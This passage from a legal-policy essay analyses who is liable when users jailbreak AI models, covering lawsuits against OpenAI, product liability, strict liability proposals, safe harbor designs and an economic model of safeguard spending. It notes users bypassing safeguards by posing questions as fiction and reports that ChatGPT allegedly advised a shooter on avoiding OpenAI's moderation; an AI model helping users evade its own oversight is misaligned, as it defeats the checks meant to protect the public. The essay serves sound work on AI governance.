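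OpenAI's argument from its terms of use seems weak, because it would not have needed a rule against bypassing its safeguards unless it expected some users to try. Presenting a real question as fiction is a simple and well-known trick, so a jury may conclude that OpenAI could have foreseen a teenager using it. OpenAI's argument about causation looks stronger, at least if the full conversations support its account of Adam's earlier history and the many referrals to help.

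Adam's own conduct could still matter because he was both the user and the person harmed. In California, a jury can reduce compensation by the injured person's share of the fault, although it would judge a 16-year-old by what is reasonable at that age. The provider could not use this argument against the warehouse owner, who had nothing to do with the jailbreak.

No trial has tested either side's account. In February 2026, Judge Murphy, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, coordinated the Raine case with other suits against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) puts the number at 12 and reports that the judge paused them all until a trial judge took over. The trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*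 (2026). By December 1, the group had 33 suits. None of these steps decided whether a user's bypass excuses the provider.

### Users who attack other people

The suits over two mass shootings are closer to the warehouse example, because the person using the model harmed somebody else. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens more in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed herself. Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting her. The province is also suing, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

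The case may involve both kinds of bypass. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police but decided against it. Her comments on a ChatGPT update that fall suggest the ban did not keep her off the service. IT之家 also cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation. If that is true, OpenAI would have trouble blaming her alone for the bypass.

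OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suits. It says that ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers could help either side, because they suggest that the safeguards often worked but also that OpenAI had plenty of warning. OpenAI adds that her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after she complained about the newer version and said she would switch to other AI tools. This supports an argument against causation, since any later help may have come from elsewhere.

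The company also denies that it had a duty to warn the police. A psychotherapist may have such a duty when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, but OpenAI says its relationship with users is different. The court could accept that argument and still let other claims continue. Unlike a duty to warn, which depends on what OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar, a claim about poor safeguards depends on what the company should have expected from its users in general.

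OpenAI made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, which suggests that OpenAI has also raised a free speech defense.

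In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause another case against OpenAI, over two deaths in a murder-suicide, because the parallel case in state court would not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not address whether OpenAI was at fault.

### Is a jailbroken model a defective product?

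A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product. If a ladder breaks because of a bad weld, the injured person can win without showing that the factory was careless. The plaintiffs in the California cases want this rule to apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

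Courts have ruled differently on similar questions. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the court's distinction between defects in the app, which product liability law covers, and "ideas or expressions within the app." In social media litigation, a California court decided that the platforms were not products but let a negligence claim proceed.

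Under the Florida court's reasoning, the warehouse owner should base the claim on the provider's filter rather than the worm's text, because the filter is part of how the provider designed the service, while the worm's code might count as expression.

The owner would still have to show that the filter was defective. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that developers argue the test for a defect is a poor fit for a model's output. This argument has some merit, because a model writes a new answer each time and its designers never chose the sentence that caused the harm. A missing filter is easier to assess, especially if a competitor had one.

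Persuading a court that an AI system is a product might therefore change less than the term "strict liability" suggests. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability as a mixture of rules that varies from state to state, with some rules close to negligence. If a court decides whether a filter was defective by comparing it with safer designs that were affordable at the time, it will look at much the same evidence as in a negligence case, and a provider with excellent safeguards could still win after a jailbreak.

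### The EU's new product rules

The EU has settled that software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, including software that customers use over the internet. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* predicts that the directive will make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective AI software.

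Under the directive, the victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, the third party's role doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A provider with defective safeguards therefore couldn't reduce what it owes by blaming the criminal who jailbroke its model. It could seek a reduction if the injured person was at fault.

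If the warehouse owner is a company, it could not claim under the directive, which covers only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for work. The directive would be more useful to a family whose relative died, or to someone whose house burned down after a worm disabled its heating controls. Even then, a court would have to decide how much resistance to jailbreaks the public is entitled to expect.

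### The case for treating AI like dynamite

US courts impose strict liability, without requiring any defect, for a few activities they call "ultrahazardous" or "abnormally dangerous." A demolition company that uses dynamite, for instance, must pay for damage from flying debris even if it took every precaution.

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that AI models with strong hacking abilities should be classed as ultrahazardous. Developers themselves say their safeguards will never be perfect, so some danger remains however careful they are. Under this proposal, the company hosting the model and the person using it could be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from either. Because a jailbreaker is often hard to find or unable to pay, the provider would usually pay in practice. Judges and juries would no longer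 have to study the latest research to decide what counts as reasonable care.

The tests of jailbreak resistance support Porcaro's claim that some risk is unavoidable. They also suggest that care can greatly reduce the risk, which weakens the comparison with dynamite. Courts consider how much reasonable care can reduce a danger, how large the danger is, and how common and socially valuable the activity is. If liability depends on whether the provider took care, courts can at least distinguish between companies that did and those that didn't.

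Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this category for risks of physical harm, so a data breach would be a difficult first case. The warehouse owner would have a better case because $2 million of food spoiled.

Courts also rarely apply this rule to dangerous objects that have left the maker's control. That helps a company that lets others download its model more than it helps one that runs the model on its own servers and can cut off any customer.

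Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. He told Axios that negligence liability can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Calo is probably right about the courts, because they have been reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. A state legislature could add AI by statute.

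### Making negligence easier to prove

A more modest proposal would keep negligence but spare some victims from having to find out what happened inside the company. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan calls for a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability. If a model does something closely resembling an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still argue to the jury that it took reasonable care.

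A court can most easily infer fault from the failure itself when a model malfunctions on its own. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court could infer fault without examining the car's software. A jailbreak is less clear, because the model did what the user wanted and people can't reasonably expect a safeguard to stop every attempt. But if a jailbreak had been public for months and still worked on a new model, as it did on DeepSeek's, a court could fairly infer that something had gone wrong at the company.

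Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence better accounts for the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. A strictly liable provider pays for the harm its model does but can't charge everyone who benefits, so it might withdraw a tool that does more good than harm. For example, a model that helps hospitals fix their software also protects patients who never pay the provider. Under negligence, a court can weigh that benefit against the danger.

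Ramakrishnan acknowledges that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. An internal report of a new jailbreak may help the provider fix it, but it also gives a future plaintiff proof that the provider knew about it. Ramakrishnan therefore also wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers are looking for these risks. The malfunction doctrine might help a little, since a developer couldn't avoid a trial just by having no incriminating records.

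### What a regulator can borrow from tort law

A regulator could use much of the same evidence to decide whether a provider took reasonable care. Old test reports, ignored warnings and competitors' safeguards are as informative in a penalty case as in a suit for damages. The reasoning about foreseeable misuse also applies, because a provider shouldn't be able to excuse a weak safeguard by saying that somebody attacked it.

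A regulator, though, doesn't have to prove that the provider's conduct injured anyone. The warehouse owner would lose if the criminal could easily have obtained the same worm from another model, but a provider that gives forbidden technical help to a subscriber in an embargoed country breaks the law even if the subscriber could have found that help elsewhere. The availability of other sources might at most persuade officials to reduce the penalty.

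The states' suits against OpenAI illustrate the difference. Eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated cases on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, and also say that some of its safeguards are easy to get around. The states describe people who came to harm, but unlike the Raine family, they don't have to trace a particular death to a particular answer to show that OpenAI misled the public.

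Regulation can also help where the threat of compensation has little effect. A company can't pay more than it owns, so a company worth $10 billion has no more financial reason to guard against a possible $500 billion catastrophe than against a $10 billion one. A conduct rule applies before anything has gone wrong, while lawsuits can take years and most viable claims settle before a court explains what the defendant should have done.

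## What should earn a provider a safe harbor?

A provider should earn a safe harbor by having outsiders test its safeguards, watching for misuse, repairing serious jailbreaks quickly and reporting them to the regulator. A written security program shouldn't be enough, because evidence from hospitals suggests that organizations can adopt a precaution the law rewards without becoming safer. Lawmakers also have to decide how much protection to give in return, and there are four main designs:

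| Design | Effect for a company that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nobody can win a covered claim against it |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes it took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise |
| Affirmative defense | It escapes liability if it proves that it met the conditions |
| Reduced penalty | It is still liable but pays less |

An affirmative defense can protect a company more than a presumption does. The company has to prove the defense, but it wins the case if it does, whereas strong evidence of carelessness can overcome a presumption.

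### Immunity for certified developers

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes giving certified AI developers full immunity from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing their models. A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies that write safety standards for AI. A developer could choose one of these bodies, pass its audit every year and receive a certificate. The warehouse owner whose food spoiled after a jailbreak, for example, could not sue a certified provider in tort, even if the provider had been somewhat careless.

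The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A certifier could also withdraw it from a developer that stopped meeting the standards. If a certifier ignored its clients' failures, the commission could revoke its license, and all its clients would lose their immunity.

Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks. Someone defrauded by phone can't sue the phone company, because a network with so many uses also has countless misuses. He fears that almost any misuse of a general-purpose AI model would count as foreseeable, and that juries without technical knowledge would write the first safety standards. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a phone network, may write the harmful text itself and can often refuse. Ball's concern about juries is stronger, because their verdicts come years late and may conflict.

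The immunity Ball proposes would not protect a provider from BIS or OFAC, because it covers only tort claims, not liability under statutes. He suggests that if lawmakers want certifiers to address another problem, such as biased algorithms, they should add protection from the statutes that cover it. By that logic, a certificate for export safeguards would have to come with some protection from export penalties.

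Ball also describes weaker versions, in which lawmakers could limit the immunity to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, or replace it with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. He expects some developers would then decline to take part.

### The Texas presumption and defenses

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* already gives AI companies a presumption of reasonable care without requiring them to do anything to earn it. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which reach $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured. Some of the law's prohibitions depend on intent, such as the one on developing a system solely to produce certain illegal sexual images, so a jailbreak would not make a provider liable under them.

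The law also provides two defenses. A company is not liable if another person uses its system in a prohibited way, which protects a provider from responsibility for a jailbreaker whether or not it had any safeguards. The other defense is for a company that discovers a violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a business using the system, or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
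- testing, including attacks by a red team
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)

This defense gives companies less reason to avoid testing for fear of what they might find. But as written, it depends only on how the company found the violation. A company whose red team found a flaw in March could leave it unfixed until December and apparently still use the defense.

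Under a separate provision, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing and can't sue if, within that time, the company fixes the violation, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent another. A safe harbor for jailbreaks should combine the two provisions, giving a provider credit for finding a flaw only if it then repairs it. But 60 days would be too long to leave a dangerous jailbreak working.

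### Ohio's defense and weaker versions of it

In 2018, Ohio passed a safe harbor for companies sued over data breaches. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a company an affirmative defense to a tort claim that poor security caused a breach. To qualify, the company must have created, maintained and complied with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. The program must suit the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. When the framework changes, the company has a year to update its program.

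Proving all this may be difficult. The law firm alert *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, from Vorys, notes that many of the frameworks have no standard certification process. A company may therefore learn whether it qualifies only after paying lawyers and experts to argue about it in court.

By October 2025, six states had cybersecurity safe harbors, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025). Utah's is easier to use than Ohio's. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that a Utah company can follow its own "reasonable security program" and needs only to "reasonably" comply with it. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* describes how Nebraska, which isn't among the six, protects qualifying organizations from class actions.

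Connecticut law bars courts from awarding punitive damages against a company that complied with a qualifying security program (Gavejian and Lazzarotti, 2021), but victims can still recover their losses.

Regulators can reduce penalties too. According to *US Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws by State*, a guide from the software vendor tenfold, an amendment to federal health privacy law allows lower fines and shorter audits for organizations that have followed recognized security practices for at least 12 months. The 12-month requirement is useful because it prevents a company from qualifying for leniency by adopting a program the week after a breach. BIS's credit for compliance programs and self-disclosure works similarly but is less predictable.

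### Strict liability with a way out

A safe harbor is worth more to a company when the underlying rule is harsh. In a *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, suggested that Congress consider making developers strictly liable for malicious use of stolen model weights. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back.

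If the rule covered only stolen weights, a developer could avoid liability by publishing its weights. Arnold would therefore cover published weights too. But that could discourage useful open development, and even very careful security sometimes fails. Arnold proposes letting developers apply for a safe harbor, or limiting strict liability to the largest developers.

An application for a safe harbor has an advantage over Ohio's defense if officials decide it before any harm occurs, because the developer then knows whether it is protected. Strict liability also gives even a careful developer a strong reason to apply, whereas under negligence it might expect to win in court and not apply.

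Arnold separately recommends strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and attaches no safe harbor to it. So if a user jailbroke a model to shut down a power grid, the developer could be liable however careful it had been. The statement does not specify what would earn the safe harbor for weights, but it calls for duties to test models, build safeguards that are hard to remove, monitor use, report problems and fix them. Most of these would also make good conditions for a jailbreak safe harbor.

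### What happened when states rewarded encryption

In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Miller and Tucker studied an earlier kind of safe harbor. Most US states had by then required companies to notify customers when their data was lost, and many of those states exempted encrypted data. Among 4,325 hospitals followed from 2005 to 2008, an exemption raised the share using encryption by about 11 percentage points.

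Encryption does not seem to have prevented data losses. Adopting it was associated with an increase of about 1.5 percentage points in a hospital's yearly chance of a publicized data loss, which averaged 1.9%. Riskier hospitals might have bought more encryption, but Miller and Tucker tried to rule this out by looking at adoption that resulted from the exemptions. They attribute the increase to lost equipment and fraud by insiders. Staff may have become careless because they thought the data was safe, and hospitals that bought encryption for legal reasons may have used it less thoroughly. In one case, a thief stole an encrypted laptop that a nurse had kept with its username and password.

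The study measured publicity rather than harm, and a lost laptop may be harmless if nobody can read its data. The exemption also spared hospitals only from notifying people, while a jailbreak safe harbor would spare providers from liability. Still, a law that protected any provider with a classifier could have a similar result, because a provider might install one and fail to maintain it.

Some states, such as New York and Massachusetts, set a better condition by withdrawing the exemption if someone had also compromised the encryption key. A hospital there could not claim the exemption for encryption that had failed to protect the data.

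There is less evidence about laws like Ohio's. *Defining "Reasonable" Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) reports a survey of organizations in Indiana, about 30% of which used an outside framework for security decisions. The share was 48% among medium and large organizations but only 17% among small ones. A safe harbor could therefore increase the use of frameworks, but a single survey can't establish that it would.

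*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on phishing, summarizes a study by Wang and colleagues which found that state anti-phishing laws raised companies' security investment overall, but not among companies operating in only one state. Those laws did not offer a safe harbor, so the study is better evidence that legislation can affect security budgets than that a safe harbor law would.

### Objections to safe harbors

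In June 2024, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed a cybersecurity safe harbor bill, "Cybersecurity Incident Liability" (Florida Governor's Office, 2024). In his veto letter, he objected that the bill protected companies that only "substantially" complied with minimum standards (quoted in Radey Law, 2024). He thought this "incentivizes doing the minimum" and could leave consumers with inadequate recourse after a breach.

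Testing how well safeguards work is the best protection against minimal compliance, because a provider can't pass just by writing a policy. A law could require independent experts to attack a model for a fixed number of hours, using some methods the provider hasn't seen, and deny the safe harbor if they find a universal jailbreak. The law shouldn't demand that a model resist attack indefinitely, because testers at the UK's AI Security Institute have broken every system they tried.

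Standards also go out of date. Ohio's one-year grace period may suit ordinary data security, but it is too long for jailbreaks, because good test results can be obsolete within a month. Ball's yearly audits would help, but a provider should also have to retest after a major change to its model or the discovery of an important new kind of attack. It would need a few weeks to retest, because otherwise a new research paper could end its protection immediately.

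If developers can choose their certifier, a certifier can attract clients by being lenient. Ball argues that developers would avoid a lax certifier because it could lose its license, and all its clients would then lose their immunity. But if one certifier served half the industry, the commission might hesitate to punish so many careful companies for one client's failure. The commission could instead assign a certifier to each developer, but this would reduce the competition Ball wants. He also suggests judging certifiers by results, such as how many incidents their clients' models cause.

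Outside audits can be misused even when the auditor is honest. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), published by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, cites a warning about "liability-washing," in which companies commission audits to escape liability. It also raises the question of whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits, which would give them a reason to audit more carefully.

Victims lose the most under full immunity. Connecticut's approach avoids this by still allowing ordinary compensation, and Ball's damage threshold would at least preserve some claims after the largest disasters. Lawmakers could also create a compensation fund. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half the money awarded in tort cases, but 85% under the federal vaccine injury program. He doesn't propose such a program for AI.

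This objection is much weaker against a safe harbor from regulatory penalties, because fines go to the state. BIS could waive a careful provider's entire fine without reducing any victim's compensation, as long as the safe harbor did not also block lawsuits.

Whatever the safe harbor's design, a provider should lose its protection if it ignores a credible warning. Ball's exceptions for recklessness and gross negligence would cover many such cases, but lawyers could argue for years over whether a slow response was grossly negligent. A fixed deadline for repairs would be easier to apply.

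### Five conditions for jailbreaks

A safe harbor for jailbreaks could require five things, each of which a provider can prove with records:

| Condition | Evidence for the provider | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | A dated report on the released version, with the testers' methods, hours and findings | A well-known jailbreak still works on release day |
| Monitoring | Records of alerts and what staff did about them | The alerts were off, or nobody read them |
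| A channel for outside reports | Time-stamped reports and replies | A researcher's warning went unanswered |
| Repair by a deadline | The dates of the first credible report and the repair, and a successful retest | The jailbreak still works with small changes |
| Disclosure to the regulator | A receipt for a complete and timely report | Internal messages show that staff knew earlier |

**Testing.** The testers' pay shouldn't depend on what they find, as Illinois already requires for auditors. They should examine each danger the safe harbor covers, since a provider's safeguards may be much stronger on some subjects than on others. If they find a serious flaw, the provider should have to fix it before release. Ohio adjusts its requirements to a company's size, but here the amount of testing should depend mainly on what the model can do, since a small company's model can be just as dangerous.

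**Monitoring.** A provider's monitoring could look good on paper but not work, as with TradeStation's lapsed alerts. An auditor should therefore open ordinary accounts, attempt some known jailbreaks without warning the provider, and check whether staff notice. To limit the loss of privacy, the law could require providers to keep flagged conversations, but not all conversations, for a set period.

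A person has to read and answer outside reports, so an automated reply like SpaceXAI's would not be enough. Researchers may also hesitate to come forward if they fear a lawsuit or a ban. According to NTIA, some commenters on its work wanted legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. A provider that wants its own safe harbor should have to promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow its published rules.

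**Repair.** The deadline for containing a jailbreak should depend on its severity, perhaps measured on a scale like the one Anthropic has drafted. For example, a provider might have one day to contain a critical jailbreak, a week for a moderate one and no deadline for a trivial one. The clock should start when a credible report arrives, because otherwise the provider could gain time by delaying its investigation. The provider could contain the jailbreak by closing accounts or temporarily blocking a whole subject, then develop a more precise filter that lets harmless questions through.

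A quick repair can't undo every kind of harm. Arnold recommends stricter precautions against harms that are hard to control or remedy, and rapid detection and repair for those a company can contain. If a jailbroken model has given someone instructions for a biological weapon, the provider can't take them back, so a repair the next day shouldn't make up for skipping the tests.

**Disclosure.** Evidence from data breach laws supports reporting to a regulator, but only above some level of severity. Kesari (2024) separated the laws by what they required and found that requiring companies to notify state regulators cut reports of identity theft by about 10%, while laws that also required reporting of low-risk breaches were counterproductive. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. Both findings can be true, because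 notification may help people limit the damage from a breach without preventing it.

A timely report shouldn't be enough by itself to justify a penalty, or providers would have good reason not to report. A provider can lose BIS's credit for self-disclosure if someone else tells the government first, but it shouldn't lose the safe harbor that way, because it can't control whom outsiders tell.

### Would the provider in the subscriber example qualify?

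In the example of the subscriber in an embargoed country, the provider had tested its model before release and blocked the jailbreak within two days of discovering it. To qualify for the safe harbor, it would have to show that outsiders had done the testing and that its monitoring worked. If a researcher had emailed the provider about the same jailbreak a month earlier and nobody had read the email, the provider would have blocked it about a month late. The provider would also have to report the jailbreak to the regulator if it was serious enough.

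Even if the provider met all five conditions, it might still have violated the embargo simply by serving the subscriber. Protection from liability for that violation should depend on different evidence, such as tests of the location block and checks for VPNs and suspicious payment details.

The result would also depend on the form of the safe harbor. Ball's immunity would not help here because no victim is suing. A presumption of reasonable care would not help either if BIS or OFAC could penalize the provider without proving fault, because liability would not depend on care. An affirmative defense could defeat the charge over the restricted help, but the provider would have to prove every condition and might lose because of a missing test report. With a reduced penalty, the provider would pay less, but the violation would stay on its record and could increase the fine for a later one.

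Texas and Ohio could not create this protection, because a state can't excuse a violation of federal export controls or sanctions. Congress would have to create it, or BIS and OFAC could write the conditions into their own penalty rules.

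## How would each standard change spending on robustness?

In theory, strict liability and a negligence standard set at the right level lead a provider to spend the same amount on robustness. In practice, low penalties, inconsistent enforcement or a safe harbor with weak requirements can make it cheaper to spend little or nothing. Strict liability can also discourage a provider from looking for bypasses.

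Economists study such effects by assuming that a company does whatever costs it least, then changing the rule to see how its choice changes.

### A provider facing a $50 million harm

In this hypothetical example, a provider's model could help a user do $50 million of harm to other people, but only if the user bypasses its safeguards. A bypass happens at most once a year. The provider can spend nothing on robustness or choose one of three yearly budgets.

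| Yearly spending | Chance of a serious bypass | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $20 million | $20 million |
| $2 million | 10% | $5 million | $7 million |
| $5 million | 6% | $3 million | $8 million |
| $12 million | 5% | $2.5 million | $14.5 million |

The expected harm is the yearly chance of a serious bypass multiplied by $50 million. Spending $2 million a year is best for society because it gives the lowest total of spending and expected harm. Raising the budget to $5 million would add $3 million a year in spending but prevent only $2 million of expected harm. Even with a $2 million budget, a serious bypass happens about once every ten years, so a bypass alone isn't proof that the provider spent too little.

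Under strict liability, the provider pays for its safeguards and for any harm. Its costs are therefore the totals in the table, and it chooses $2 million. The regulator doesn't have to know anything about classifiers to get this result, only how much harm the bypass did.

Suppose a court applying a negligence standard considers spending $2 million a year on robustness to be reasonable care. A provider that spends this much owes nothing after a bypass, so its total cost is $2 million a year. If it spent nothing, it could expect to pay an average of $20 million a year in damages, so it again chooses to spend $2 million.

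A court could also set the wrong standard. If it required $5 million of spending, the provider would comply, because spending only $2 million and paying for every bypass would cost $7 million on average. If it required $12 million, the provider would find it cheaper to spend $2 million and pay for the harm. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, points out that a standard this high is in effect strict liability.

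The need to prove causation can reduce the waste from a $5 million standard. A $5 million budget would stop only four of every ten bypasses that get past $2 million worth of safeguards. A provider that spent $2 million would be liable only for those four, so it would expect to pay $2 million in damages. Its total cost would be $4 million, less than the $5 million cost of complying. A regulator enforcing a conduct rule doesn't have to prove causation, so it is more likely to get the extra spending even when it is wasteful.

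### Who bears the remaining harm

With the $2 million budget, an average of $5 million of harm remains each year. The provider pays for that harm under strict liability, but under negligence the victims bear it, or the public does if the harm is to national security.

The choice of standard also affects how many people use the model. Shavell distinguishes a company's level of care from its level of activity, using taxis as an example. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for the pedestrians they still hit, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares include the cost of those accidents, so people take fewer rides.

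Suppose the provider has a million subscribers and the remaining harm is proportional to their number, so that each subscriber adds $5 of expected harm a year. In a competitive market, a strictly liable provider would raise the yearly price by about $5, and a subscriber who values the service at only $3 more than the old price would cancel. Under negligence, that subscriber would keep the service and gain $3, while other people would bear an extra $5 of expected harm.

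This supports strict liability only if subscribers receive nearly all the benefits of the model, which Ramakrishnan doubts. If this subscriber used the model to fix free software, and those repairs were worth $6 a year to other people, the cancellation would lose $9 of benefits to avoid $5 of harm. Nobody knows these figures for a real model, so we can't tell from the theory whether strict liability would make AI services too expensive or negligence would make them too cheap.

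Courts have some control over how much a model is used, even under negligence. Shavell shows that the best negligence standard is usually a little stricter than the level of care that would otherwise be ideal, because the extra expense raises the price and reduces use. A court might also decide that releasing a model at all was careless. Ramakrishnan makes this point in reply to Gabriel Weil, a law professor who argues that a developer can't be held liable for negligence if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm. Courts have accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and Ramakrishnan expects them to treat a dangerous model similarly.

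Ramakrishnan has the better argument about the decision to release a model, but Weil's concern still applies to smaller decisions. A court could call a release reckless, but it would be unlikely to find a provider negligent for accepting one more subscriber. Strict liability affects both decisions, although courts normally reserve it for activities that are uncommon as well as dangerous. That limit will make strict liability harder to impose on AI as powerful models become common. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) criticizes the limit.

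Potential victims can also reduce the harm, for instance by installing security updates. If a provider had to compensate them for every loss, they would have less reason to take these precautions. Shavell proves that no liability rule can give both sides the right incentives when each side's care and level of activity affect the harm, because the injurer and the victim can't both bear the whole loss. A fine largely avoids this problem because the money goes to the state, so victims still have a reason to protect themselves.

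### Penalties that are too small

So far, the provider has expected to pay the full $50 million after every serious bypass for which it is liable. Under strict liability, a $5 million limit on the penalty would change its choice. So would a $50 million penalty that officials impose only one time in ten, perhaps because they rarely learn of a bypass:

| Penalty for a serious bypass | Provider's cost if it spends nothing | Provider's cost if it spends $2 million | Cheaper choice |
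|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million every time | $20 million | $7 million | Spend $2 million |
| $5 million every time | $2 million | $2.5 million | Spend nothing |
| $50 million one time in ten | $2 million | $2.5 million | Spend nothing |

In the second and third cases, the provider saves $500,000 a year by having no safeguards, while the expected harm to everyone else rises from $5 million to $20 million.

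The penalty doesn't have to match the harm exactly. If *F* is the average penalty per bypass, spending $2 million is cheaper than spending nothing when:

0.4*F* > $2 million + 0.1*F*

This is true if *F* is more than about $6.7 million. The provider would not raise its budget to $5 million until *F* passed $75 million. Officials could therefore misjudge the harm badly and still get the right spending from this provider, although a penalty below $50 million would not cover the full harm.

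If officials catch only one bypass in ten, they can make up for it by setting the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of a penalty. A bypass that causes $50 million in harm would then carry a $500 million penalty, which averages $50 million per bypass. But a company may not have $500 million, and a court may think it unjust to penalize one company for the nine cases that nobody caught.

Under BIS's maximum of about $374,000 for a violation with a low transaction value, the provider's spending would depend on how many violations officials charged for each bypass. If they charged only one, the provider would spend nothing. To make the $2 million budget worthwhile, they would have to charge at least 18 violations at the maximum if they caught every bypass, or about 180 per bypass caught if they caught one in ten. In a case BIS considered ordinary, the penalty would start no higher than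 the price of the subscription, giving the provider almost no reason to spend anything.

Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, has complained that the current limits are too low, and the example supports this, at least when subscriptions are cheap and officials charge only a few violations. The proposed limit of $1.2 million would reduce the number of charges needed from 18 to 6, but a provider that expected a warning letter would still not spend the money.

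### A shutdown as a penalty

A government order can cost a provider far more than a fine. A model that earns $1 billion a year after running costs would lose about $49 million in an 18-day shutdown, roughly as long as Fable 5's:

$1 billion × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ $49 million

If officials ordered a shutdown like this after every serious bypass, the provider in the example would choose the $2 million budget even without a fine. If they ordered one after every tenth serious bypass, the average loss would be $4.9 million per serious bypass, which is too small to make the provider choose that budget. Adding a $5 million fine for every bypass would raise the average to $9.9 million, which is enough.

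The cost of a shutdown, though, depends on the size of the business, not on the harm. A provider earning $20 billion a year from its model would lose nearly $1 billion in an 18-day shutdown. If it expected this after every serious bypass, it would choose the $12 million budget, even though the last $7 million prevents only $500,000 of expected harm.

The example also assumes that better safeguards make a shutdown less likely. The bypass that led to Fable 5's shutdown was apparently minor. If somebody finds a trivial bypass every year whatever the provider spends, and officials respond with a shutdown one time in five, the provider would lose an average of about $10 million a year with any of the four budgets. The threat of a shutdown would then give the provider no reason to choose a larger budget, but it would give the provider a reason to keep bypasses quiet, block more harmless requests,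 or stay on good terms with officials.

### A $1 million checklist

A safe harbor can also lead a provider to buy the wrong precautions. Suppose the law imposes strict liability with full penalties but exempts any provider that completes a checklist. Completing it costs $1 million a year and leaves the chance of a serious bypass at 35%. The provider chooses the checklist because effective safeguards, together with paying for the remaining harm, would cost it an average of $7 million.

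The total cost to society is then $18.5 million a year, almost as much as with no safeguards. Similarly, when states exempted encrypted data from their notification laws, hospitals bought encryption, but their data losses did not fall.

The checklist would do less damage if it only reduced the penalty. Here are the provider's expected costs if it completes the checklist, buys $2 million worth of effective safeguards, or does both, assuming that the checklist adds nothing to those safeguards:

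| Provider's choice | Checklist removes the whole penalty | Checklist halves the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | $1 million | $9.75 million |
| Effective safeguards only | $7 million | $7 million |
| Both | $3 million | $5.5 million |

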